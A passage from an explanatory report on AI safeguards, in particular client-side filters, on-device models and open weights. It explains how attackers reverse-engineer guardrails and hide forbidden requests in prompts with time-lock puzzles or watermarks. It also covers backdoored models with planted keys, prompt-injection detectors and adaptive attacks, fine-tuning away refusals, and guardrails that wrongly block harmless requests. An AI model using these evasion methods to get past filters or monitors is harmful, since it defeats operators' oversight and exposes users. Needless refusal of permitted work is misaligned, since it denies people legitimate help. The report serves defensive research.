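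Giving each device its own filter would do more to protect honest travellers, because the hotel owner could no longer be sure that an injection tested at home would work elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such variants might stop about half the attacks. But a booking page has many visitors, so an injection that works on only half of their laptops would still bring the owner many expensive bookings. The developer would also have to test thousands of variants for false alarms, and a single published hash could no longer confirm that a traveller had received the genuine file.

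Some people object to keeping a filter private at all. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the equipment, and security engineers have distrusted secret designs ever since. Attackers can also approximate a private filter without having a copy. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) trained stand-ins for the filters of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 using only the services' responses. Given a blocked input and an allowed one, the stand-ins ranked the blocked input as riskier 86 to 96 percent of the time. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) found that white-box access to one filter made attacks on others more effective, so an attacker with a good stand-in may need few queries to the real service.

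A cipher can stay secure after an attacker captures the machine because its security depends on a key, which is short and easy to replace. A topic filter has no key, so anyone with the weights can check which wordings it accepts. Kerckhoffs's argument is a good reason to test a filter as if the attacker had a copy, and to expect little from secrecy alone, but it is not a reason for the operator to hand out copies. Keeping the filter on a server lets the operator count attempts and close accounts, even if the attacker knows exactly how the filter works. The operator can also notice the queries an attacker needs to build a stand-in for the filter.

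The other argument for openness is that more people will find and report a public filter's weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have broadly welcomed crowdsourced searches for ways around AI safeguards. Such searches don't require a public copy. Human testers attacked Anthropic's server-side filter for more than 3,700 hours and found only one fully successful attack. AISI's automated method later defeated the filter. An operator that wants a harder test can give the weights to a few chosen testers without putting a copy on every traveller's laptop.

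## Small filters guarding larger models: the theoretical limits

A filter that fits on a laptop is at a disadvantage even if nobody tampers with it and no attacker has a copy to practise on. The model on the operator's server usually has far more knowledge and more time to process each prompt. For example, a user might ask for an essay in a language that the large model handles well but the filter can barely process.

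Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, every filter much faster than the model will miss certain harmful prompts, however well it is engineered. Their proof uses a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle.

### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anybody can read, but only after a set amount of computation. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced the idea in 1996 as a way to send messages to the future. The sender can make a puzzle quickly, but the reader has to carry out t steps one after another, and using more computers does not speed this up.

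Their puzzle relies on repeated squaring. The sender multiplies two prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and chooses a starting number r. The reader squares r, keeps only the remainder after dividing by n, squares that remainder, and so on, t times. The solution is:

s = r^(2^t) mod n

For a toy example, take p = 11 and q = 23, so n = 253, and square 2 ten times:

2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71

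(The 3 appears because 16 squared is 256, which is 3 more than 253.) Each step needs the result of the one before, so ten people could not share the work.

Anyone who knows p and q can take a shortcut. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 1,024. By a theorem of Euler's, subtracting multiples of (p − 1)(q − 1), here 220, from the exponent leaves the remainder unchanged. Subtracting 220 four times reduces 1,024 to 144. Since 144 = 128 + 16, it is enough to multiply the result after seven squarings, 36, by the result after four, 9. The product, 324, leaves a remainder of 71.

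The shortcut takes seven squarings and a multiplication instead of ten squarings, so it saves very little here. But the number of operations it needs depends mostly on the size of n and hardly at all on t. If n has 2,048 binary digits and t is a billion, the sender needs a few thousand multiplications while the reader needs a billion.

Small numbers such as 253 are easy to factor, but nobody knows a practical way to factor a well-chosen number with 2,048 binary digits on an ordinary computer. Decades of experience suggest that repeated squaring has no shortcut without the factors, although nobody has proved this. A large quantum computer could break this puzzle, but researchers have designed other puzzles that may resist quantum attacks.

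### A prompt that a fast filter cannot recognise

Theorem 1 starts with a program G that writes innocent prompts, such as ordinary travel questions. The prompts must have high entropy, meaning that writing them involves many unpredictable choices. For every such G, Ball and colleagues prove, there are a program G′, which writes prompts about as fast as G, and a language model M′ with these properties:

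- Prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output.
- If time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can distinguish prompts written by G′ from prompts written by G.

Such a filter can block the harmful prompts only by blocking innocent ones about as often.

The proof shows how to build M′ from any ordinary model M. To send a forbidden request, G′ takes four steps:

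1. It makes a time-lock puzzle and uses the shortcut to find the solution.
2. It encrypts the request with a key derived from the solution.
3. It joins the puzzle and the encrypted request into one string of bits, which looks random to anyone who has not solved the puzzle.
4. It writes a prompt the way G would, but uses the string wherever G would make a random choice.

For example, suppose G is equally likely to write "hotel" or "hostel" next. G picks one at random, whereas G′ takes the next bit of the string and writes "hotel" for 0 and "hostel" for 1. If "hotel" instead has a probability of three quarters, G′ reads two bits and writes "hostel" only for 00. A reader who sees "hotel" can't tell which of the other three pairs G′ read, so the method carries that uncertainty forward and later words resolve it.

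The finished prompt reads like any other travel question. M′ recovers the string from the prompt's words, does the squarings, decrypts the request and answers it. If M′ finds no hidden request, it answers the visible question as M would, so testers who try ordinary prompts will almost never see a difference between M and M′.

The filter may contain a full description of this trick and can recover the string, but an innocent prompt also yields random-looking bits. Detecting a hidden request requires solving the puzzle, which takes more time than the filter has.

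The prompt needs high entropy to have room for the puzzle. With 2,048-bit numbers, the string is more than 4,000 bits long. At four bits per word, the prompt needs more than a thousand words. Limiting prompt length would therefore make the trick harder, though a smaller puzzle might be enough against a filter that has only a tenth of a second to run.

"Significantly faster" is a demanding condition in the formal version. M′ takes roughly t steps for each word or piece of a word, and the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and t were a trillion, the theorem would cover only filters that take fewer than about a million steps. A filter a thousand times faster than the model would take a billion steps, so the theorem would not rule it out.

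Ball and colleagues argue that a filter is useful only if it takes less computation to run than the model it guards. If the filter were equally powerful, the operator could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would also have to make sure the filter was trustworthy. They apply this argument to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who want an AI system without goals of its own to guard more powerful systems. Bengio's group accepts that the guard would have to be as intelligent as the system it oversees.

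On a laptop, the available memory and the time a user will wait limit the filter anyway. An operator could give a filter on its own server as much computing time as the model gets. Theorem 1 would then no longer apply, but the cost would roughly double.

### Secret keys, output filters and rewritten prompts

The other theorems cover more powerful filters but need stronger assumptions about the model or about harm.

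| Theorem | What the filter does | What the result assumes | Which filters fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts or rejects prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those significantly faster than the model |
| 2 | Accepts or rejects prompts | One-way functions exist, and the attacker and the model share a secret key | All that run in polynomial time |
| 3 | Accepts or rejects prompts | Public-key encryption exists, and the model holds a private key | All that run in polynomial time |
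| 4 | Accepts or rejects outputs | Time-lock puzzles exist, and harm has a suitable definition | All efficient filters, including some slower than the model |
| 5 | Rewrites or rejects prompts | A watermark survives the filter's edits, and the attacker and the model share a secret key | All that run in polynomial time and make only those edits |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. In Theorem 2, G′ encrypts the request with the shared key and hides the result in the wording of a prompt, as before. In Theorem 3, anyone can encrypt a request with the model's public key, which the filter may also know, but only the model can decrypt the request.

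A bigger filter does not help in either case, because "polynomial time" includes practically any program an operator could run. But the model must be set up to help the attacker, perhaps because someone planted the key during training. The operator should therefore care where its model came from, but these theorems don't give an ordinary traveller a way to get an essay.

By Theorem 4, for every model M there are a model M′ and a definition of harm under which M′ produces harmful answers that no efficient output filter can distinguish from M's answers. M′ hides a puzzle in the wording of its answer, and the answer is defined as harmful if solving the puzzle reveals a harmful message.

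In their proof, Ball and colleagues therefore choose the definition of harm to suit the result. They acknowledge that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, and an output filter can usually recognise a school essay. They are more concerned about answers whose effects are hard to judge, such as a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

In the main version of Theorem 4, neither the filter nor the user can solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues note that an easier puzzle also works, but only against filters that stop running before they could solve it. A user could then run a laptop for a week to read a message that a filter could not find in a second.

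A filter could block the attack in Theorem 1 by paraphrasing every prompt, because changing the words changes the hidden string and destroys the puzzle. Theorem 5 addresses such filters by replacing the puzzle with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in text that only someone with the key can detect. G′ writes watermarked prompts, and M′ produces harmful output whenever it detects the watermark.

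The theorem shows only that paraphrasing doesn't help if the watermark survives the filter's edits, and Ball and colleagues say that fully provable watermarking is still out of reach. A filter that rewrote prompts more drastically might remove the watermark, but it would also be more likely to change what the traveller meant.

### From constructed models to real ones

These theorems show that filtering fails for certain models, but they don't give a failure rate for any filter in use. Unlike ordinary models, the models in question extract a hidden string from the prompt and then square a number a billion times. Ball and colleagues concede that M′ may be contrived, but they argue that flaws that first seemed contrived have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. The warning is fair, but we can't infer from one famous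 case how often such flaws lead to attacks.

The theorems also apply to a filter on the operator's server if it is much faster than the model. Running the filter on the client matters here only because a laptop restricts how large and slow the filter can be.

Ball and colleagues prove that no general method of filtering works for every model. A fast filter could still work for a particular model, although nobody has proved that one does. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further, presenting the work as showing that systems with such filters "can never be completely safe". Ball and colleagues also go beyond their proof when they conclude that safety can't be achieved by filters outside the model.

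*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a position paper, cites the theorems in arguing that monitoring an AI system in use can't guarantee its safety in general. It also accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. Keeping a travel assistant on topic might be such a problem. If the server accepted only a city, a pair of dates and a budget instead of free text, with 10,000 cities, 11,000 pairs of dates and 100 budgets to choose from, a request would carry about 33 bits, far too few to hide a time-lock puzzle. A model with a planted secret could still treat one combination as a signal. Travellers would also lose the ability to ask for anything outside those fields, such as a quiet room.

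In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for a similar limit in real models. They observed that much safety training makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible. Their filters sampled several answers from a model and selected one that seemed safe. As the filters examined more answers, the rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero for every model.

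This is weak evidence for a permanent floor, because the study used keywords to decide which answers were harmful. A refusal that mentions a forbidden subject might count as harmful, and no amount of filtering would remove such errors. The models also contained no hidden puzzles, so the experiment did not test Ball and colleagues' construction.

### Small and large filters on the same tests

In practice, a small filter can outperform a very large model on the attacks it was built for. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Perplexity and two American universities, compared filters of many sizes on the same web pages. Most of the prompt injections came from real websites that a browsing assistant had visited. The researchers replaced private details on each page, kept the injection unchanged and made a matching page without it.

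They trained their own filter, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 of these pairs and tested it on another 9,175. They also asked general-purpose models whether each test page contained an injection. The table shows results for HTML, the code from which a browser builds a page. Half the pages contained an injection, so we can estimate the share detected from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

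| Filter | Weights | Injections detected | False alarms on clean pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.8 billion | 98% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 11% | 1.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 74% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 82% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not published | 98% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not published | 80% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not published | 98% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not published | 97% | 14% |

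Llama 3.1 has ten times as many weights as BrowseSafe-Guard but caught only about a ninth as many injections at the same false-alarm rate. On this test, training for the task mattered much more than size.

The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages. The test also leaves out the hardest attacks. An automatic classifier and keyword rules selected candidate pages from real websites, and three large models then voted on which ones contained injections. An injection that all of these missed could not enter the test, so the results provide little evidence about attacks that a filter lacks the capability to recognise.

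Even a false-alarm rate of 1.4 percent can be a nuisance when attacks are rare. If one page in a thousand contains an injection, BrowseSafe-Guard would catch 98 of the 100 injections in 100,000 pages but also flag about 1,350 clean pages, so about 93 percent of its warnings would be false.

A stricter setting reduced false alarms to about 1 percent or less in all three text formats tested. At that setting, the filter caught about 97 percent of injections in HTML, but only about 84 percent in Markdown, a simplified text format. A browser extension can read the HTML directly, so it can use the format in which this filter works best.

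BrowseSafe-Guard took 213 milliseconds per HTML page and 81 per Markdown page on a graphics processor. Chen, Zhang and colleagues put its cost at $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented data-centre processor, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading large models. A model of this size could fit on many laptops but would probably run more slowly there.

Size may matter more when an attack is unfamiliar. In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained filters with 4 and 8 billion weights on synthetic web pages, then tested them on similar pages and on three kinds of attack from other research: deceptive pop-ups, injections visible on the screen (VPI-Bench), and hidden attempts to steal private data (EIA). The table shows the share of attacks detected.

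| Filter | Weights | Similar pages | Pop-ups | VPI-Bench | EIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard, small | 4 billion | 97% | 71% | 86% | 96% |
| WebAgentGuard, large | 8 billion | 98% | 90% | 88% | 94% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 86 million | 3% | 2% | 0% | 93% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 11 billion | 1% | 4% | 69% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | Not published | 50% | 80% | 70% | 97% |

The two WebAgentGuard filters were almost equal on familiar pages, but the smaller one missed about three times as many pop-ups. It did slightly better on EIA, so the larger filter was not always better. The scores in the last two columns don't account for false alarms because those tests contained only attacks, so a filter that rejected every page would score 100 percent. Llama Guard 3 Vision did badly despite its size, probably because its developers designed it to catch harmful requests and answers, not injections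 in web pages.

The WebAgentGuard filters took 2.2 and 3.2 seconds per check on a data-centre processor. The browsing assistants took 5.4 to 7.7 seconds to choose each action, so a filter running alongside them would cause little delay. But on a laptop, the filter might finish after the assistant.

Ball and colleagues conclude from their theorems that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues found a practical reason to keep a separate filter. They had 15 models carry out tasks on pages containing injections, and separately asked the same models whether the pages contained one. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had recognised the injection in the separate test. Claude Opus 5.5 both recognised and followed the injection on 16 percent of pages, compared with 1.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A check with no other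 task could have helped in these cases, because the models followed attacks they could recognise while they were working on the user's task.

Like the filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked, BrowseSafe-Guard gave little protection against an adaptive attack. The attack, which needed no cryptography, succeeded on 84 percent of tasks with the filter and 94 percent without it, given up to 64 attempts per task.

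## When the model itself runs on the attacker's device

Suppose the operator ships the large model inside the travel extension to avoid paying for every answer. The traveller's laptop now does all the computing, and the assistant works offline. But the server no longer receives any prompts, so its filter G, which used to run no matter what the user did to the extension, can no longer check them.

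When the traveller types a prompt x, the extension runs an input filter, computes the model's answer y and runs an output filter. It displays y under this condition:

F_in(x) = accept and F_out(y) = accept

A hostile user can load the model's file into another program that displays y for every x. G's condition still held under this kind of tampering when the model ran on a server, but no condition holds when the model runs on the user's device. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but the user can change its weights.

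The operator also can no longer ban accounts. This sets the chance of a ban after each failure to zero in the earlier formula for success before a ban, so a user who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually if each wording has any chance of passing. The operator also cannot recall the model after someone discovers a serious flaw, because a hostile user can keep the old version.

The operator is better off in one respect, because an essay written on the traveller's laptop costs it nothing. The topic filter is therefore hardly worth defending any more. The operator still has to worry about answers that could help someone harm other people, and about the weights themselves if it paid to train them and doesn't want competitors to have them.

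### Open weights and optional filters

Some developers give up the second concern and publish their weights for anyone to download. Meta has done this with its Llama models, and it publishes its safety filter, Llama Guard, as a separate model. Users can run the weights of a Llama chat model with any program they like. Nothing in the weights file calls Llama Guard, so running the filter is optional. Even if the licence required the filter, an attacker could ignore the licence.

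An app developer may still have good reasons to add the filter. For example, a homework helper for schools could run Llama Guard on every answer, which would benefit pupils who use the app as intended. But someone who wants unfiltered answers doesn't need to attack the app, because the same model is available outside the app.

Packing the filter and the model into one file would not change this, because someone with white-box access can find and remove the part that computes the verdict. The developer therefore has to put the safeguard into the weights that generate the answer. Ordinary safety training does this by teaching the model to refuse certain requests, but researchers have repeatedly shown that brief further training (fine-tuning) can remove the refusals. Even fine-tuning for a harmless task can weaken them by accident.

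A cautious developer therefore asks what the model could do with its refusals removed. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), before the company released the weights of its gpt-oss models. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. This supported releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, but it doesn't justify releasing a more capable model, and it depends on OpenAI's researchers having tried as hard as a real attacker would.

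### Apple's on-device model

A company can also put a model on its customers' devices and keep the weights closed. Protection then depends on the operating system blocking every other route to the model.

Apple (2025) gave app developers access to an on-device language model with about 3 billion weights through a system interface called the Foundation Models framework. An app sends its prompt to the framework and gets an answer back, without loading the model itself. Apple compressed most of the weights to 2 bits each, so they take up roughly 750 megabytes. A file that size is easy to copy, so keeping it secret depends entirely on restricting who can read it.

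The framework includes filters, which Apple calls guardrails. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) explains that one filter checks everything that goes into the model, including the app developer's own instructions. Another checks the output, so it can block a harmful answer even if the prompt got past the first filter. Apple also tells developers that they remain responsible for what their apps produce.

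This looks much more like Anderson's reference monitor than a browser-extension filter does, because the app has no way to reach the model except through the check. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, from RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, reports that neither users nor apps can directly access readable weights, "as far as we can determine". The guarantee holds only while the operating system keeps the device's owner out. An iPhone's owner ordinarily can't run software that Apple has not approved, but a Mac's owner has more freedom and can switch off some of the system's protections.

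In 2025 an outside researcher who uses the name BlueFalconHD published readable copies of safety-rule files that Apple ships in encrypted form. The files list phrases for the system to reject or replace. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, trebligdivad, found one that combined many rules about death with rules for capitalising Apple's brand names. A device's owner can therefore extract part of the filter, as happened with TOM-Skype's keyword lists. But reading the rules doesn't imply the ability to switch them off, and the published files contain neither the language model's weights nor those of Apple's learned filters.

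Apple gives app developers more power over the filters than the device's owner has. Early testers complained that the filters blocked harmless requests. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one person working on a camping app reported that more than half of their prompts failed, including questions about purifying water. Another could not ask for the capital of France in one test version, but could ask for the capitals of fictional countries. An Apple employee offered a permissive setting for apps that summarise existing text, which developers could use "to turn the guardrails off".

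The forum post *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* describes a developer's attempt to get facts about the snooker player Judd Trump in a test version of iOS 27, where the permissive setting worked for plain text but not for answers in a structured format. The setting also doesn't affect the model's training, so the model can still refuse prompts that the filter allows. In another post, *Foundation Models*, the developer of a health app reported that with the permissive setting the filter let every prompt through but the model itself refused. The same prompts had worked in iOS 26. The filters and the refusals are therefore separate layers, and Apple can change how the model refuses even if the developer hasn't changed the app. These are individual complaints about unfinished software, and they don't give a false-alarm rate.

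Apple gave developers a second route to the model. Its *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit for teaching the model new skills through an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones. Members of Apple's developer programme who accepted its terms could download the base model's files and run them in an ordinary programming environment on a Mac or Linux machine. Apple's instructions do not mention the system filters at that step, and they tell developers to test their adapters for safety.

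This seems to conflict with RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, a more technical account by the same researchers, which says that, to their knowledge, nobody could prompt the model without passing through the filters. The claim may be right for apps on a customer's phone, but a guarantee about the model has to cover every copy, including those on developers' machines. Apple has since closed this route for new versions. The last toolkit doesn't work with version 27 of its systems, and a reply in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, apparently from Apple, confirms that the company no longer supports adapters. But the copies that developers downloaded for version 26 still exist.

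In RSAC's attack, the attacker is a third party who controls part of a web page or e-mail that the app feeds to the model, but not the device or the app. In a test of 100 random prompts, RSAC got past the filters and the model's training 76 percent of the time. Apple then hardened its systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026.

The victim here is an honest owner, so the result doesn't show how well Apple's design holds up against a hostile one. It shows how slowly a filter on a device can change. RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025, more than five months before the update, and owners who don't install the update remain exposed. RSAC saw no sign that criminals had used the attack. It estimated that between 100,000 and a million people had apps that could expose them to it. The range is wide because the researchers based it on the number of app store reviews.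 RSAC gives no success rate for the hardened systems. Apple lists a new version of the model for 26.4, so the improvement may lie in the filters, the model or both.

The same operating-system protections now guard a stronger model than they did in 2025, so an owner who gets past them gains more. In June 2026 Apple announced two new on-device models, one again with 3 billion weights and the other with 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. Apple also uses separate guardrail models for different languages.

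### How often people have extracted models from apps

Most app developers don't control the operating system. They put the model in the app's package and, if they protect it at all, encrypt it. The processor can't compute with encrypted weights in the ordinary way, so the app has to decrypt them before it runs the model, which puts the readable weights in the device's memory.

In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Sun, Sun and colleagues searched 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning. In *DeMistify* (2024), Ren, Zuo and colleagues describe a program that locates the model in an app and the code around it, then makes the app's own code run the model on an attacker's inputs. The attacker therefore doesn't need a separate copy of the weights.

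Some developers go further and compile the model, which turns its layers and weights into machine code for a particular processor. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that reverses the compilation, partly by using a language model to interpret the code.

| Study | What the researchers tried | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2021 | Finding models with no protection | 1,468 apps with machine learning | 41% of apps |
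| Sun and colleagues, 2021 | Extracting protected models from running apps | Apps that protected their models | 66% of apps |
| Ren and colleagues, 2024 | Reusing the model through the app's own code | 1,511 leading apps with on-device models | 82.73% of apps |
| Li and colleagues | Rebuilding compiled models | 88 compiled programs, weights at full precision | Nearly identical models |
| Li and colleagues | Rebuilding compiled models | 8 compiled programs, weights compressed | Similar models, 72% average accuracy |

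If Sun and colleagues' 66 percent success rate held across all protected apps, an attacker could have taken models from about 80 percent of the apps they found: the 41 percent without protection, plus 66 percent of the remaining 59 percent. They used only unsophisticated techniques, so a determined attacker could probably have taken models from more.

These numbers come from ordinary apps, where many of the models did jobs such as recognising faces or scanning bank cards. They are not extraction rates for language models, and they are weak evidence about a model that the operating system guards. Li and colleagues tested 12 common types of network, and eight compressed programs are too few to give a reliable average. Compression made exact recovery harder in their tests, which is somewhat reassuring for developers of phone models, but a thief may be satisfied with a copy that behaves similarly.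 The figures from ordinary apps are the relevant ones for the travel extension, because its model sits in a folder that the browser has to read.

Two reviews from 2026 suggest that defences still lag behind attacks. *SoK*, the survey of AI on phones, sorts the defences into obfuscation, authorisation (the model works only for approved apps or users), trusted hardware that keeps part of the computation out of the attacker's reach, and watermarking. It concludes that all of them give only partial protection and reduce speed or convenience. A watermark, for instance, can help an owner prove that a rival stole a model, but only after the theft. The survey also finds that many published attacks depend on strong assumptions about how developers deploy their models.

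Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 works published from 2019 to 2025 and found that research effort doesn't match the threats. About a quarter of the attack papers concern model theft, compared with half of the defence papers. Roughly a third of the attack papers concern inputs designed to mislead a model, but no defence papers do. A client-side filter needs this kind of defence, because evading a filter means misleading it. Researchers have worked on the problem outside on-device inference, but developers will find few solutions that fit on a phone.

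### Training a model to resist changes

Anyone who controls the device can delete a filter and fine-tune away a refusal, but the developer may be able to train the weights so that this fine-tuning fails. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) proposes a method for this called TAR.

TAR rehearses the attack during training. The developer starts with a model that already has some safeguard, makes a temporary copy and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would. They then measure how much forbidden ability the copy has regained and adjust the original weights so that the next simulated attack regains less. They repeat this with many different attacks, while also training the model to stay good at ordinary tasks. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that make this sum small:

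L_keep(θ) + λ × average of L_resist(A(θ)) over simulated attacks A

Here A(θ) stands for the weights after attack A. L_resist is large if the attacked model has regained the forbidden ability, L_keep is large if the unattacked model has become worse at ordinary tasks, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The main experiments used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and multiple-choice questions about topics related to biological, chemical and computer attacks. These proxy questions let researchers test for dangerous knowledge without publishing any. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that the safeguard withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in most of their attacks, with scores staying near the 25 percent expected from guessing. The safeguard also lowered the model's score on a standard test of general knowledge from about 67 to 55 percent.

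Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and a related method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that the protection was much less durable than the original tests suggested. Small changes to the test, even a different random seed, could make a safeguard fail where it had previously held. They warned that even a careful evaluation can easily mislead people about tamper resistance, though they did not conclude that it is impossible. They asked researchers to make narrower claims about which attacks a method withstands.

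The random seed is the most telling detail. A seed fixes arbitrary choices, such as the order of the training examples, and no attacker would regard changing it as a clever idea. If it can decide whether the safeguard survives, an average over a few runs is the wrong measure. Suppose that each of 20 slightly different fine-tuning runs has an independent 10 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

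1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

The attacker can keep the one that works and publish it.

*TamperBench* (2026), a shared test suite, responds to part of this criticism. It compares 21 open models, some with added defences, under nine kinds of tampering, and tunes each attack to each model to make the comparison fairer. But the list of attacks is still fixed, so passing shows only that a model withstood those nine, which is the weakness Anderson saw in tiger teams.

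TAR can still be useful for making attacks take more work, but it gives no guarantee, because nobody has shown a minimum amount of work that an attack must take.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

TAR and ordinary safety training share the difficulty of suppressing forbidden material that the model already learned in its initial training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead tried leaving that material out of the initial training text.

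Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering material related to biological threats out of the training text. They used a list of terms to flag potentially harmful documents and a classifier to judge the doubtful ones. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge and showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

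O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this training through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood. This is the best published evidence that a safeguard can keep working against someone who has the weights.

If a model can already answer a question but refuses to, the attacker only has to fine-tune it to stop refusing. The training examples don't need to contain any dangerous information, so someone who knows nothing about the subject can prepare them. If the model was never trained on the dangerous material, the attacker has to find that material, work out which of it is correct and train the model on it. An attacker who can do all that needs the model's help less.

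So filtering the training data makes the most difference against novices, who would also gain the most from a chatbot's advice. It does little against an expert with a good library. It is also not an absolute barrier to an attacker with more computing power. The tests used up to 300 million tokens, about 0.05 percent of the roughly 550 billion that O'Brien and colleagues used to train each model, and such an attacker could go well beyond that.

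A simpler way around the gap is to put the missing information into the prompt, as a search tool would. When O'Brien and colleagues did this, the filtered models could use the information, because leaving out facts doesn't remove the general ability to read and reason. A server operator could check what the search tool returns, but when the model runs on the user's own machine, the user decides what it reads.

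The evidence has other limits. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model recognises facts, but not whether it can help somebody carry out a difficult laboratory project. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained. Filtering out all of that biology would make the model useless to students and doctors.

In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford studied how model size affects filtering, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens from the training text did less damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep than removing whole documents. The method became more effective as the models grew. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing.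 These results are encouraging, but the models were still far smaller than the leading ones, and medicine may be easier to separate from other knowledge than some dangerous subjects are.

A developer has to choose what to leave out before training begins. A developer who has already released a model can't apply the method to the copies in circulation, and retraining from scratch is the most expensive way to correct a mistake. Almost every company that builds an application starts from a model that another company trained, so it can't make this choice itself.

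The method also works only for knowledge that a developer can separate from everything the model needs for its intended use. The travel operator could not use it to stop the model from writing school essays, because an essay on the fall of Rome and a guide to the Forum draw on the same history and command of language. A model trained on nothing about ancient Rome would serve visitors to the city poorly.

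## Obfuscation and tamper-resistant code

The travel operator can't choose what its model learned, but it can try to make the extension's code unreadable. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. Tamper-resistant code also checks itself for changes and stops working if it finds any. Either way, the program still runs on the user's laptop, so the value of both techniques depends on what a user can do with code they can run but not understand.

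### An ideal obfuscator

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak and colleagues defined virtual black-box obfuscation, the strongest protection anyone could reasonably ask for. Under this definition, someone who holds the obfuscated program should learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by choosing inputs and observing the outputs.

An obfuscator O turns a program P into O(P), which must give the same output as P on every input without being unreasonably larger or slower. Take any efficient attacker A who receives the code of O(P) and answers a yes-or-no question about P. For each such attacker there must be an efficient simulator S that has only oracle access to P, written S^P, and says yes about equally often:

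Pr[A(O(P)) = yes] ≈ Pr[S^P = yes]

*On White-box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (2008) lists stronger definitions of obfuscation, in which the simulator must compute a whole value or produce something that looks like the obfuscated code. Barak and colleagues proved that no general method can meet even the weakest definition, in which the simulator only has to answer a yes-or-no question.

### A program that nobody can obfuscate

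Their proof uses two small programs that share two secret strings, a and b, each made of 128 random bits:

C(x) = b if x = a, and 0 otherwise

D(P) = 1 if P(a) = b, and 0 otherwise

The program C outputs b when run on the hidden point a. The program D takes another program as input, runs it on a, and tests whether the result is b.

An attacker with only oracle access to these programs can't distinguish C from a program Z that outputs 0 on every input. C outputs 0 unless its input is a, and a trillion guesses would find a with a probability of about 3 in 10²⁷. D outputs 1 only when it is given a program that outputs b on input a, and the attacker would have to write that program without knowing either string.

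An attacker with the code runs D on C and gets 1, whereas D on Z gives 0. Obfuscating C doesn't help, because O(C) has to behave like C, so D(O(C)) is also 1. The attacker learns something they could not have learned from oracle access, without having to understand the code.

Barak and colleagues then joined C and D into one program with a switch that selects between them. An attacker who holds an obfuscated version makes two copies, sets the switch differently in each and feeds one copy to the other. If D outputs a and b instead of 1, the attacker recovers both secrets and can write out the original program in full. (Programs with a fixed input length need an extra step, because the code of C may be too long for D to read at once.)

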